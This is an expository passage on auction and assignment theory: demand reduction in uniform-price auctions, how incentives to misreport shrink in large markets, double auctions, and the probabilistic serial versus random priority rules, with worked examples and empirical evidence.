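In 1961, William Vickrey proposed an auction that removes this incentive by charging each winner for the rival bids that her units displace. If A takes both units, she displaces only B's bid of 8, so she pays 8 in total and keeps a surplus of 12. Honest bidding is then strategy-proof (SP), but bidders can pay different prices for identical units. Most sellers use uniform pricing or charge winners their own bids.

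### Equilibrium with few bidders

A's gain depended on knowing B's bid, but demand reduction also occurs when bidders know only the distribution of each other's values. *Bidding behavior in multi unit auctions* (2016) reports laboratory experiments with two bidders and two units. It credits Robert Wilson (1979) and Kerry Back and Jaime Zender (1993) with first finding demand reduction in equilibrium.

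In an example from Ausubel and colleagues, two bidders compete for two units. Each bidder values both units equally, at an amount $v$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. Suppose one bidder bids her true value for a first unit and zero for a second. The other also bids honestly for her first unit and considers raising her second bid from $b$ to $b + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. With probability $\varepsilon/100$, the increase wins her a second unit, worth $v - b$ more to her than she pays for it. With probability of about $(100-b)/100$, her second bid still loses and raises the price of her first unit by $\varepsilon$. Her expected surplus changes by

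$$\frac{\varepsilon}{100}\,[(v-b)-(100-b)] \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(v-100)}{100},$$

which is negative for every $v$ below 100. Her best second bid is therefore zero, whatever her value. Each bidder gets one unit for nothing, and the expected total value of the units is 100, compared with about 133 if both went to whoever valued them more.

The same auction also has an equilibrium in which both bidders bid honestly. If one bidder bids her true value for both units, her second bid sets the price whenever each bidder wins one, so her rival cannot lower the price by withdrawing his own second bid. This equilibrium exists only if the second unit is worth exactly as much as the first. If it is worth even slightly less, the equilibrium with zero revenue is the only symmetric one in which bids rise with value.

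Ausubel and colleagues prove a more general result for bidders with independent private values who can each win up to a share $\lambda$ of the supply and value every unit equally. An efficient equilibrium exists only if $1/\lambda$ is a whole number. With a limit of 25 percent, honest bidding gives the four highest bidders a quarter each, and the bid of a fifth bidder, who wins nothing, sets the price. With a limit of 30 percent, the three highest bidders take 90 percent and the fourth gets the remaining 10. The fourth bidder's losing bid for a further 20 percent then sets the price, so she has a reason to lower it. The US Treasury's limit is 35 percent, which also doesn't divide the supply evenly.

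The theorem rules out full efficiency but doesn't measure the loss. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) bounds the welfare loss at the worst equilibrium, without assumptions about market size or the distribution of valuations.

### How more bidders weaken the incentive

Now let each of $n$ bidders value the $q$-th unit at $v - cq$, so each additional unit is worth less to her. Buying one more unit raises the price by $\mu$. Her best bid for the $q$-th unit is $\mu q$ below its value to her, because buying that unit raises the price of all the units she buys.

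If her rivals do the same, their bids fall by $c + \mu$ with each additional unit. A price increase of 1 therefore makes each of them give up $1/(c+\mu)$ units. To get one more unit, she must raise the price enough for her $n-1$ rivals to give up one unit between them, so

$$\mu = \frac{c+\mu}{n-1}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \mu = \frac{c}{n-2}.$$

Ausubel and colleagues find this price impact in the unique linear equilibrium with more than two bidders. As $n$ grows, it goes to zero and bids approach bidders' true values.

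Suppose $v = 100$, $c = 1$, and the supply is 20 units per bidder. If everyone bid honestly, the price would be 80 and each bidder would have a surplus of 200. The last column of the table shows the most one bidder could gain by misreporting if all the others were honest, which is $cq^2/(2(n^2-1))$ with $q = 20$.

| Bidders | Equilibrium price | Gain from misreporting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 25 |
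| 10 | 77.5 | 2.0 |
| 102 | 79.8 | 0.02 |

The gain falls in proportion to $1/n^2$, for the same reason as in the square-root economy. The result depends on her rivals buying more when the price falls, because their extra purchases limit how far she can push it down.

### A buyer who can move the price at any market size

Watt gives an example in which rivals do not respond to the price. There are $N$ units and $N$ buyers. All but one buyer each want one unit and value it at 1. The last buyer demands $2 - p$ units at price $p$ and can buy fractions of a unit.

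If everyone reports honestly, the price is 1, and the last buyer wants exactly one unit. Her marginal value falls steadily from 2 to 1 over that unit, so the whole unit is worth 1.5 to her and her surplus is 0.5. Now suppose she reports that she wants only one unit and values it at a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Since there are $N$ units for $N$ buyers who each ask for one, every price between 0 and $\varepsilon$ clears the market. She still gets her unit, but at a price of almost zero, so her surplus is about 1.5. She gains about 1 from misreporting, regardless of the number of buyers.

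Her rivals want $N-1$ units at every price from 0.1 to 0.9. Once she stops competing for more than one unit, nobody else wants the extra quantity, so the price can fall.

Her influence also depends on supply being close to the number of buyers. With $N-1$ units or fewer, her rivals would buy every unit at a price of 1 even without her, so she cannot lower the price. With $N+1$ units or more, the price is zero even if she bids honestly. She can lower the price only when supply is between $N-1$ and $N+1$, a range that stays two units wide however large the market becomes.

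When the number of rivals is uncertain, supply is unlikely to fall inside this window, but the probability declines slowly as the number of potential rivals grows. Suppose there are $M$ potential rivals, with $M$ even, and each independently wants a unit with probability one half. Let supply be $M/2 + 1$. The large buyer bids her true value for her first unit and almost nothing for any more. If exactly $M/2$ rivals want a unit, she gains about 1; otherwise her payoff is essentially unchanged. Her expected gain is therefore about the probability of getting equal numbers of heads and tails in $M$ fair coin tosses, which falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$.

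This is close to the rate that Azevedo and Budish prove for every envy-free mechanism with finitely many possible types. Their bound on the expected gain shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of participants. The example shows that no general result for uniform-price auctions can guarantee a much faster rate without a further condition on demand.

### Demand that responds to the price

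Buyers with more varied values provide such a condition. In Watt's contrasting example, $N$ buyers each want one unit, and their values are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. Whatever one of them reports about her value, the price stays between two neighbouring values among the other $N-1$ buyers. Those $N-1$ values divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $N$ gaps with an average length of $1/N$, so one buyer can on average move the price by at most about $1/N$. (When the highest losing bid sets the price, a buyer who wants only one unit cannot profit even from this, since she never sets the price she pays. A buyer who wants several units can.)

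Each buyer's demand still drops from one unit to none when the price passes her value. But the drops occur at different prices, so average demand is $1-p$, which falls smoothly as the price rises. In the coin-toss market, average demand is half a unit at every price between 0 and 1.

Watt calls the property that separates the two cases strong monotonicity. Demand $D$ is strongly monotone if there is a number $m > 0$ such that, for any two price vectors $p$ and $p'$ at which buyers are active,

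$$[D(p') - D(p)] \cdot (p - p') \;\ge\; m\,\|p - p'\|^2.$$

With one good, this means that a price cut of $x$ raises the quantity demanded by at least $mx$. The ordinary law of demand requires only that a price cut not reduce the quantity demanded, so demand that doesn't change with price satisfies it.

For a single good, a short calculation shows how the condition limits manipulation. Suppose every buyer's demand is strongly monotone with the same $m$, and nobody can buy more than $\bar{x}$ units. By misreporting, one buyer can change her own purchase by at most $\bar{x}$, and the other $N-1$ buyers must absorb the difference. Each of them changes her purchases by at least $m$ for every unit of change in the price. The price therefore moves by at most $\bar{x}/(m(N-1))$. Since she buys at most $\bar{x}$ units, her gain is at most

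$$\frac{\bar{x}^2}{m(N-1)}.$$

Only buyers who are active at the relevant prices count toward the bound. If a market has a thousand registered bidders but only ten would buy near the clearing price, the bound is the same as for a market of ten.

In a replicated economy, strong monotonicity of the original economy's demand is also necessary for price changes from a single report to shrink in proportion to $1/N$ at every level of supply. In random markets, it is enough for average demand under the distribution of types to be strongly monotone. Watt proves that the most any participant can gain ex post is then smaller than a multiple of $1/N^{1-\varepsilon}$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, with a probability that approaches one as the market grows. The expected gain shrinks at the same rate. In a market of 10,000, ignoring constants, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is one hundredth and $1/N$ is one ten-thousandth.

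Azevedo and Budish's theorem is still needed because the faster rate doesn't always apply. If goods come in whole units and buyers have only finitely many possible values, average demand is flat between those values, so strong monotonicity fails and only the slower guarantee applies. Watt's condition for indivisible goods is that the probability that a random buyer's demand differs between two price vectors grows at least in proportion to the distance between the vectors. A designer can check this directly from the distribution of preferences.

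### Double auctions and large equilibria

In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks. Suppose there are $m$ buyers who each want one unit and $m$ sellers who each own one. The auctioneer ranks all $2m$ bids and asks, and any price between the $m$-th and the $(m+1)$-th lowest clears the market. One well-studied rule sets the price at the top of this range. Under this rule, a seller who trades never sets the price she receives, so sellers report honestly, but a buyer may set the price she pays, so buyers bid below their values.

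With one trader on each side, the buyer pays her bid whenever it exceeds the seller's ask. If the seller's cost is uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer with value $v$ who bids $b$ trades with probability $b$. Her expected surplus is $(v-b)b$, so she bids half her value. With $m$ traders on each side and all values and costs uniform, there is an equilibrium in which every buyer bids $\frac{m}{m+1}v$.

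| Traders on each side | Buyer's bid as a share of value | Share of possible gains from trade lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.26% |

The share of gains lost shrinks much faster than the misreports. In a large market, each buyer shades her bid by an amount proportional to $1/m$, which prevents only about a quarter of one trade on average, however large $m$ is. The buyers and sellers in these lost trades have values that differ by an amount of order $1/m$, so the expected loss is also of order $1/m$. Total gains from trade grow in proportion to $m$, so the share lost is proportional to $1/m^2$.

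Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams analysed this auction in 1989. Watt reports that they showed that the most a trader can gain by misreporting and the distance between her best report and the truth both shrink at least as fast as $1/N$. The result requires values and costs to come from distributions whose density never falls below some positive number. This condition also makes average demand and supply strongly monotone. In 1994, Aldo Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams studied rules that can set the price anywhere in the clearing range, so both sides may misreport. They found misreports of order $1/m$ and an efficiency loss of order $1/m^2$. Gresik and Satterthwaite regard incentives to misreport as inherent in small markets with private values.

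Economists can rarely solve for equilibrium bids when bidders want several units and have different values for each. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) describe the computation as typically intractable, even when bidders agree on the distribution of values. Swinkels (2001), in *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions*, avoids this problem by deriving what happens in large auctions without finding the bids in small ones. In his model, bidders may want several units, draw their values from different distributions and be uncertain about total supply and demand. Equilibria are generally inefficient in a finite auction, but they come arbitrarily close to efficiency as the auction grows, under both uniform and pay-as-bid pricing.

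*Depth and Efficiency of Large Double Auctions* (Swinkels and Cripps, 2006) extends this approach to markets where participants may own or want several units. Values need not be independent, but they must satisfy a condition called "a little independence". As the market grows, the inefficiency of every nontrivial equilibrium disappears at a rate of $1/n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The rate in the uniform example is therefore not peculiar to traders who each want or own a single unit.

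### When no single price clears the market

A uniform price that balances supply and demand may not exist if sellers have fixed costs or buyers want goods only in certain combinations. Suppose two power plants can each produce 100 units. Their only costs are for starting up, 2,000 for the first and 3,000 for the second, so they break even at prices of 20 and 30 per unit. At price $p$, buyers want $200 - 2p$ units. Below 30, at most the first plant runs, producing 100 units, but buyers want more than 140. Above 30, both plants run and produce 200 units, but buyers want fewer than 140. At exactly 30, the second plant is willing to produce either nothing or 100 units, so total supply is 100 or 200, but buyers want 140.

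Electricity markets often handle start-up costs with "uplift" payments, which cover a plant's losses when the market operator runs it at a price below its average cost. If the price is 25, the second plant earns 2,500 and receives an uplift of 500. If its owner reports a start-up cost of 3,400 and the operator still runs the plant, the uplift rises to 900, so she gains 400 without changing the price. A larger market removes this gain only if more competition makes the operator likely to run another plant instead.

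In *A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets*, Milgrom and Watt (2025) propose charging buyers a percentage more than sellers receive. In the example, the mechanism can pay sellers 30 and charge buyers 50. The first plant runs, and the second, which would only break even, stays idle. Buyers want exactly 100 units at a price of 50. Every participant gets what she likes best at the price she faces, and no plant receives a payment based on its own reported costs.

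The markup of two-thirds is large because one plant supplies the whole market. In larger markets, Milgrom and Watt let production exceed consumption by an amount that depends on the size of individual plants, not on the number of participants. The markup covers the cost of this excess, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as trade grows.

A false report can now change both the price and the markup. The markup is at most of order $1/N$, so changing it gives a participant little additional influence. The mechanism is envy-free on each side of the market, so it is strategy-proof in the large (SP-L). With a finite list of types, the expected gain from misreporting shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. If average demand and supply are strongly monotone, Milgrom and Watt obtain a rate close to $1/N$, which holds ex post with high probability. Fixed costs therefore do not prevent approximate honesty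 in a large market, as long as the designer doesn't reimburse participants according to their own reports.

### Demand reduction in practice

Experiments with real stakes have found demand reduction. John List and David Lucking-Reiley observed it in internet auctions with two bidders and two units. With Richard Engelbrecht-Wiggans, they later auctioned sports cards to larger groups and found that competition reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) reports that demand reduction decreases significantly when there are more bidders or more units.

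Spectrum auctions provide the clearest examples outside the laboratory. Governments usually sell licences in ascending auctions, with bidding on all of them at once, so the theorems for sealed bids don't apply directly. But the incentive to bid for less remains, because similar licences tend to sell for similar prices and bidders can see when their rivals reduce their demands. Ausubel and colleagues describe a German auction of ten blocks of mobile spectrum in October 1999. It ended after two rounds, with the two main bidders winning five blocks each. In another German auction the following August, Deutsche Telekom could probably have ended the bidding by asking for two blocks, but it kept bidding for three for about 40 more rounds. It eventually bought two and paid about $2 billion extra. Three months later, almost the same companies took part in an Austrian auction under similar rules.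 All but one reduced their demands at the first opportunity, and prices finished only 15 percent above their low starting level.

Most wholesale electricity markets use uniform pricing, but the strategic participants in these markets are sellers, who gain by withholding supply or raising their offers. Catherine Wolfram found evidence of this in the early years of the British market. California's wholesale electricity spending rose from $2 billion in the summer of 1999 to $9 billion a year later, and Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed more than half of the increase to market power.

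Treasury auctions have many more participants, but they are less competitive than that number suggests. In the United States, the five largest bidders typically bought nearly half of each issue. It is hard to measure how much such bidders shade their bids because researchers must infer what the securities are worth to them from those same bids. Ali Hortaçsu and David McAdams used Turkish data to compare the pay-as-bid auction with a hypothetical uniform-price one. The pay-as-bid auction raised more revenue ex post, but they could not reject the hypothesis that the two formats raised the same expected revenue. The comparison does not isolate demand reduction, because bidders also shade their bids in pay-as-bid auctions.

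The US Treasury began experimenting with uniform pricing in 1992 and adopted it for all marketable securities in 1998. In the auctions that switched, the share bought by the five largest bidders fell by 10 percentage points. Demand reduction would have this effect, since large bidders who cut their demands leave more for small ones. Friedman had predicted the same change for another reason. He expected small investors to be more willing to take part if they didn't have to guess the clearing price to avoid overpaying. The fall is consistent with both explanations.

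## Dividing objects by lottery: the probabilistic serial rule

Universities rarely auction dormitory rooms, and cities don't sell places in public schools. Without prices, they can still assign these by lottery. If two students want the same room, each can get it with probability one half. In what economists call the random assignment problem, each participant ranks the objects and receives at most one. A mechanism turns the rankings into each person's probability of receiving each object.

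The simplest mechanism is random priority, also known as random serial dictatorship. An organiser puts the participants in random order, and each in turn takes her favourite remaining object. Random priority is strategy-proof (SP) at every market size, because a participant's report doesn't affect her place in the order, and when her turn comes she can do no better than take what she likes most.

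Random priority can give every agent a worse lottery than another feasible assignment would. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms* (Che and Kojima, 2010) gives an example with four agents and one copy each of two objects, $a$ and $b$. Two agents prefer $a$ and two prefer $b$, but all would take either rather than nothing. When two agents with the same favourite come first in the order, the second takes the other object. Each agent therefore gets her favourite with probability 5/12, the other object with probability 1/12, and nothing with probability 1/2. All four would rather have their favourite with probability 1/2 and never get the other object. This is feasible, because the agents who prefer $a$ can trade their 1/12 chances of $b$ for the other agents' 1/12 chances of $a$.

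A random assignment is ordinally efficient if no other assignment gives every participant at least as high a chance of getting one of her top $k$ objects, for every $k$, and gives some participant a strictly higher chance for some $k$.

Random priority can also waste an object, leaving it unassigned in some orders while an agent who would accept it gets nothing in others. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2026) gives an example with four agents, each of whom accepts only two objects. Agent 1 prefers $a$ to $c$, agent 2 prefers $b$ to $c$, and agents 3 and 4 prefer $b$ to $a$. If agents 1 and 2 choose before the others, they take $a$ and $b$, and nobody takes $c$. In some other orders, both $a$ and $c$ are gone when agent 1 chooses. Each outcome has probability 1/6. Basteck and Ehlers prove that every SP mechanism that treats identical agents identically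 and always produces an efficient final assignment has at least this much waste at some profile.

### The eating procedure

In *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) proposed an alternative, the probabilistic serial rule. It treats each copy of an object as one unit of probability, which agents "eat" from time 0 to time 1. Each agent always eats her favourite remaining object, at a speed of one unit per unit of time. When an object runs out, the agents eating it move on to their favourite of those left. The amount of an object that an agent has eaten by time 1 is her probability of getting it. The organiser then draws an assignment from a lottery that matches all these probabilities.

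In the market with four agents, two eat $a$ and two eat $b$, and both objects run out at time 1/2. Each agent gets her favourite with probability 1/2 and never gets the other object.

The rule is ordinally efficient because of the order in which objects run out. If an agent has eaten some $b$ but prefers $a$, then $a$ must have run out before she started on $b$, and so before $b$ ran out. Suppose several agents could all gain by trading shares in a circle. Each would receive an object that ran out before the one she gave up. Around the whole circle, some object would then have to run out before itself, which is impossible.

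The rule is also envy-free, because at every moment each agent eats her favorite of the objects still available, which she likes at least as much as whatever anyone else is eating. By Azevedo and Budish's theorem, it is therefore strategy-proof in the large (SP-L). Random priority is not envy-free. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) proves that no SP mechanism can be both envy-free and efficient after the draw, so any change that made random priority envy-free would make it lose at least one of the other two properties.

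Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proved that, with at least four agents and four objects, no mechanism is at once SP, ordinally efficient and symmetric (agents who report the same ranking get the same lottery). Dasgupta and Mishra (2020) point out in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model* that random priority has all three properties when there are three agents. In larger markets random priority is no longer ordinally efficient, while the probabilistic serial rule is ordinally efficient but not SP.

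### A lie that pays among three agents but not among six

Suppose there is one copy each of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Agents 1 and 2 rank them $a, b, c$, and agent 3 ranks them $b, c, a$. Agent 1 values $a$ at 1, $b$ at 0.9 and $c$ at 0. She considers reporting $b, a, c$.

| Market | Agent 1's report | Chance of $a$ | Chance of $b$ | Chance of $c$ | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 1 copy of each object | $a, b, c$ (honest) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.65 |
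| 3 agents, 1 copy of each object | $b, a, c$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.70 |
| 6 agents, 2 copies of each object | $a, b, c$ (honest) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.65 |
| 6 agents, 2 copies of each object | $b, a, c$ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.60 |

If everyone is honest, agents 1 and 2 finish $a$ at time 1/2. They then join agent 3 on the remaining half of $b$, which lasts until time 2/3. After that, only $c$ is left. Agent 1 has spent 2/3 of her time on objects she values.

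If she starts with $b$, it runs out at time 1/2, when half of $a$ is left. Agent 3 then moves to $c$, her second choice, while agents 1 and 2 share the rest of $a$, which lasts until time 3/4. Agent 1 gets less $a$ than before but more $b$, and her total of the two is 1/12 larger because she starts on $c$ later. Since she values $a$ and $b$ almost equally, the larger total more than makes up for the $a$ she has lost.

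The same lie hurts the liar if we double the numbers of agents and copies and just one of the four agents who prefer $a$ tells it. Three agents eat $a$ and three eat $b$, so both objects run out at time 2/3 and nobody leaves early for $c$. The liar still spends only 2/3 of her time on the objects she values, and she spends all of it on the one she likes less. With three or more copies of each object, $a$ runs out before $b$ despite her lie, but $b$ still runs out at time 2/3, so her lottery is the same as with two copies.

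In the small market, one agent could reverse the order in which $a$ and $b$ ran out. In the larger ones she can't, because under honest reporting $a$ runs out too long before $b$. But in some large markets the two run out at closer times, and one agent can still reverse their order.

### How enough copies make honesty exactly optimal

To keep the market balanced as it grows, let there be $k$ copies each of $a$ and $b$, and $2k-1$ copies of $c$. Let $2k$ agents rank the objects $a, b, c$ and $2k-1$ rank them $b, c, a$. With $k = 1$, this is the market with three agents. For every $k$, if one of the agents who rank $a$ first reports $b$ first instead, the majority of one for $a$ becomes a majority of one for $b$, so $b$ runs out first.

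An honest agent gets $a$ with probability $1/2$ and $b$ with probability $1/(8k-2)$. The liar gets $b$ with probability $1/2$ and $a$ with probability $1/(4k)$. If she values $a$ at 1, $b$ at $v$ and $c$ at 0, the lie pays when

$$\frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{4k} \;>\; \frac12 + \frac{v}{8k-2}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad v > 1 - \frac{1}{4k}.$$

| Copies of $a$ and of $b$ | Agents | The lie pays if $b$ is worth more than | Most she can gain by this lie |
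|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 39 | 0.975 | 0.012 |

An agent with $v = 0.9$ benefits from the lie when there are one or two copies, but not when there are three or more. An agent with $v = 0.99$ stops benefiting only at 25 copies. For any number of copies, some agent is close enough to indifference to benefit, so the rule isn't strategy-proof at any of these sizes, but those who can still benefit gain little.

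Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, prove the general result. For a given list of object types and a given utility function, honest reporting is a weakly dominant strategy for an agent if there are enough copies of every type, no matter how many other agents there are or what they report. This result is exact, whereas most large-market theorems only bound the gain from misreporting. Echenique and colleagues, whose own guarantee for bundles is approximate, call the result "eventually exact".

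The bound depends on two numbers. Let $D$ be the difference in utility between an agent's best and worst options, counting the outside option, and let $d$ be the smallest difference between any two neighbouring options in her ranking. Then honesty is dominant for her if every object has at least

$$x\,\frac{D}{d} \text{ copies}, \quad\text{where } x \approx 1.76 \text{ solves } x \ln x = 1.$$

With values of 1, 0.9 and 0, the ratio $D/d$ is 10, so 18 copies are enough. Eighteen seats per school are also enough for a family that finds ten schools acceptable, if its utility falls by equal steps from the first school to the outside option. If the family's top two schools differ by only a hundredth of the full range, the bound rises to 177. The bound is enough whatever the others report, so it is larger than the three copies that were enough in the table.

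A rough version of the argument shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose the agent eats something other than her favourite available object for a total time $\lambda$. She loses at least $\lambda d$ in expected utility by doing so. She also leaves up to $\lambda$ units of better objects uneaten, which may still be there when she comes back, but she has to share them. Nobody stops eating an object before it runs out, so the number of agents eating it never falls. If $q$ copies run out within one unit of time, at least $q$ agents are eating at the end, and $\lambda$ extra units can last them only about $\lambda/q$ longer. She gains at most $\lambda D/q$ from the extra time. Delays to one object can also delay others, so the full proof needs a larger constant, but the comparison is still between $\lambda d$ and a multiple of $\lambda D/q$.

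Both sides are proportional to $\lambda$, which is why honesty can become exactly optimal. In the square-root exchange economy, by contrast, the loss from a slight exaggeration was so small that the gain exceeded it at every market size. Rankings don't allow exaggerations with such small losses, because an agent who puts $b$ above $a$ loses a fixed amount of utility per unit of time she spends eating $b$ while $a$ is available.

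### Advice for an agent who isn't indifferent

Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, turn the dependence on indifference into a measure of how far a mechanism is from strategy-proofness. With the utility of each agent's last choice set to zero, a mechanism is $r$-partially strategy-proof if honesty is dominant for every agent who values each object at no more than $r$ times the value of any object she ranks above it. Full strategy-proofness is the case $r = 1$. For the probabilistic serial rule with three agents and three objects, the largest such $r$ is 3/4, the threshold in the first row of the table. An adviser can therefore tell participants in a market of this size to be honest if their second choice is worth less than three quarters of their first, whatever the others report. As copies of a fixed list of objects are added, the largest such $r$ approaches 1.

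They also split strategy-proofness into three conditions on how an agent's lottery may change when she swaps two neighbouring objects in her ranking. Swap monotonicity requires that her lottery either stay the same or give her a higher chance of the object she moved up. Upper invariance requires that her chances of the objects ranked above the pair stay the same, and lower invariance requires the same for the objects below it. The probabilistic serial rule satisfies the first two conditions but violates lower invariance. In the market with three agents, swapping $a$ and $b$ cut agent 1's chance of $c$ from 1/3 to 1/4, which was her only reason to lie. With six agents, the same swap left her chance of $c$ at 1/3.

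The violation is hard to avoid. Mennle and Seuken (2016) prove in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* that no mechanism can satisfy upper invariance, lower invariance, ordinal efficiency and symmetry together, even when swap monotonicity is not required.

A weaker guarantee holds without any condition on the number of copies. Balbuzanov, in *Convex strategyproofness with an application to the probabilistic serial mechanism*, shows that for any ranking and any reports by the others, there is some utility function consistent with that ranking under which the agent does best by reporting truthfully. This guarantee doesn't help agent 1 if her utility function is a different one.

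### How much a liar can gain, and whether people lie

A designer may care more about how much agents can gain by lying than about which agents can gain. Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, prove that when there are at least as many agents as items, an agent who lies can get at most 1.5 times the utility she would get by being honest. The worst cases arise when she values some items at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0, so that her utility almost equals the time she spends on the items she wants.

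Their proof compares the procedure when an agent is honest with the procedure when she is absent. If an agent stops eating, no object runs out sooner, so the objects she wants last at least as long without her as they do under any lie. The time until they run out in her absence is therefore an upper limit on how much of them she can get. In the market with three agents, $a$ and $b$ last until time 2/3 if agent 1 is honest and until time 1 if she is absent, which is 1.5 times as long. With her best lie, she can eat them only until time 3/4. Wang and colleagues prove that the ratio of the time in her absence to the time under honesty never exceeds 1.5.

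The limit is higher when agents can receive several items and go on eating until nothing is left. Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, find a worst-case factor of $2 - 1/2^{n-1}$ for $n$ agents. With two agents this is 1.5. For example, suppose agent 1 wants $a$ and $b$ almost equally and has no use for $c$, while agent 2 ranks the items $b, c, a$. If both are honest, agent 1 eats all of $a$, agent 2 eats all of $b$, and they share $c$. If agent 1 starts with $b$ instead, she gets half of it and then all of $a$, because agent 2 moves on to $c$. Her utility rises from 1 to almost 1.5. The worst-case factor rises towards 2 as the number of agents grows, so these bounds alone don't show that the gains from misreporting become small in large markets.

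Worst-case results also assume that the liar knows everyone else's ranking and can work out her best lie. The second assumption is strong because finding the best lie is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large market. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, average gains from lying were small even with few agents and items.

Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg (2014), in *An experimental study on the incentives of the probabilistic serial mechanism*, tested how people behave under the rule in simple laboratory settings. According to *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2015), subjects were less likely to misreport where misreporting was a Nash equilibrium, meaning a best reply to what the others did, but misreported to a significant degree where it couldn't improve their allocation. This is close to the opposite of what theory predicts. If people misreport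 for reasons other than gain, adding copies until the gain disappears won't necessarily make them honest.

Misreporting matters because the rule's efficiency and envy-freeness are defined relative to the reported rankings. *An equilibrium analysis of the probabilistic serial mechanism* (Ekici and Kesten, 2016) shows that truthful reporting is always an equilibrium in the limited sense that no agent has a lie that would be better for her under every utility function consistent with her ranking. In other equilibria, the assignment may be neither efficient nor envy-free with respect to agents' true preferences.

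### Two rules that become one

In a large market, the choice between random priority and the probabilistic serial rule may matter little. Che and Kojima prove that, for a fixed list of object types, the two rules' lotteries converge to each other as the number of copies of each type grows.

The reason is easiest to see if random priority gives each agent a lottery number between 0 and 1 and lets low numbers choose first. Each object then has a cutoff, the lottery number of the agent who takes its last copy. An agent with the number 0.3 gets her favourite among the objects with cutoffs above 0.3. Under the probabilistic serial rule, at time 0.3 she eats her favourite among the objects with run-out times above 0.3. If the cutoffs equalled the run-out times, her chance of getting $a$ would equal the time she spends eating $a$. The cutoffs vary with the draw, but with many copies they are very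 likely to be close to the run-out times.

In the example with two objects and four agents, each agent had a 1/12 chance of getting the object she liked less. Now suppose there are $q$ copies of each object and $4q$ agents, half of whom prefer each object. The first $2q$ agents in the order get all the copies. If $X$ of them prefer $a$, then $|X - q|$ agents get the object they like less. This number grows in proportion to $\sqrt{q}$, so each agent's chance of getting the object she likes less falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{q}$. With 100 copies of each object, the chance is about 1 percent. Under the probabilistic serial rule, this chance is zero for every $q$.

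As the two rules converge, random priority becomes nearly efficient. The probabilistic serial rule becomes nearly SP, because any report, honest or false, leads to almost the same lottery as it would under random priority, where lying never helps. Che and Kojima cite Parag Pathak's comparison of the rules, which used data on about 8,000 students in New York City. Many students would have had a better lottery under the probabilistic serial rule, but the difference was small. Random priority is easier to explain, and participants can see how the lottery works. These are reasons to keep it when the difference is this small.

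Random priority can still be inefficient almost always in a large market. According to Che and Kojima, Manea showed that when preferences are random, the probability of some ordinal inefficiency approaches one. An assignment is inefficient in this sense even if only one pair of agents has tiny shares to trade, while Che and Kojima's result concerns the size of the shares.

Liu and Pycia show that the coincidence extends beyond these two rules. They consider mechanisms in which a small fraction of agents cannot greatly change anyone else's lottery. Any two such mechanisms that are symmetric, asymptotically efficient and asymptotically strategy-proof give nearly the same lotteries in a large market. Liu and Pycia conclude that designers can choose among existing mechanisms with these properties on grounds such as tradition or simplicity.

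Che and Kojima identify one inefficiency that remains even with many copies of each object. If agents are uncertain how popular each object is in the whole population, the two rules still converge to each other, but their common limit may not be ordinally efficient. Under this uncertainty, no symmetric mechanism can be both SP and ordinally efficient, even in a continuum market.

### More copies or more kinds of object

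All of these results assume a fixed list of object types. If a market grows by adding new types, with one copy of each, an agent's influence may not shrink. Suppose there are 1,000 separate groups of three agents, each with its own $a$, $b$ and $c$. Everyone ranks the three objects of her own group above all others, in the same order as in the original example. Each group finishes its own three objects at time 1, whether or not one member lies, so no group affects another. In this market of 3,000 agents and 3,000 objects, the lie still raises agent 1's utility from 0.65 to 0.70.

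Liu and Pycia give an even simpler case. If an object has one copy and only two agents want it, each agent's report has a large effect on the other's lottery, however many other agents the market has. They rule this out for random priority by requiring that the number of copies of each object grow at least as fast as the number of agents.

When a market grows from three agents and three objects to four of each, the threshold $r$ in Mennle and Seuken's measure falls from 3/4 to 1/2, so agents can safely report truthfully under fewer utility functions. *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* counts the sets of rankings at which some agent could gain by lying. With more than five agents and more than five objects, almost all sets are of this kind. The count includes cases where the agent could gain only a little, and it does not cover markets with hundreds of copies of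 the same five objects.

Whether a real market has many copies or many types depends on how finely participants distinguish the objects. Seats at the same school are usually interchangeable. For university housing, Che and Kojima suggest grouping rooms by building and size and treating rooms in the same group as identical. If students also care about the floor, the view and the neighbours, each room is its own type, and the theorems about copies no longer apply.

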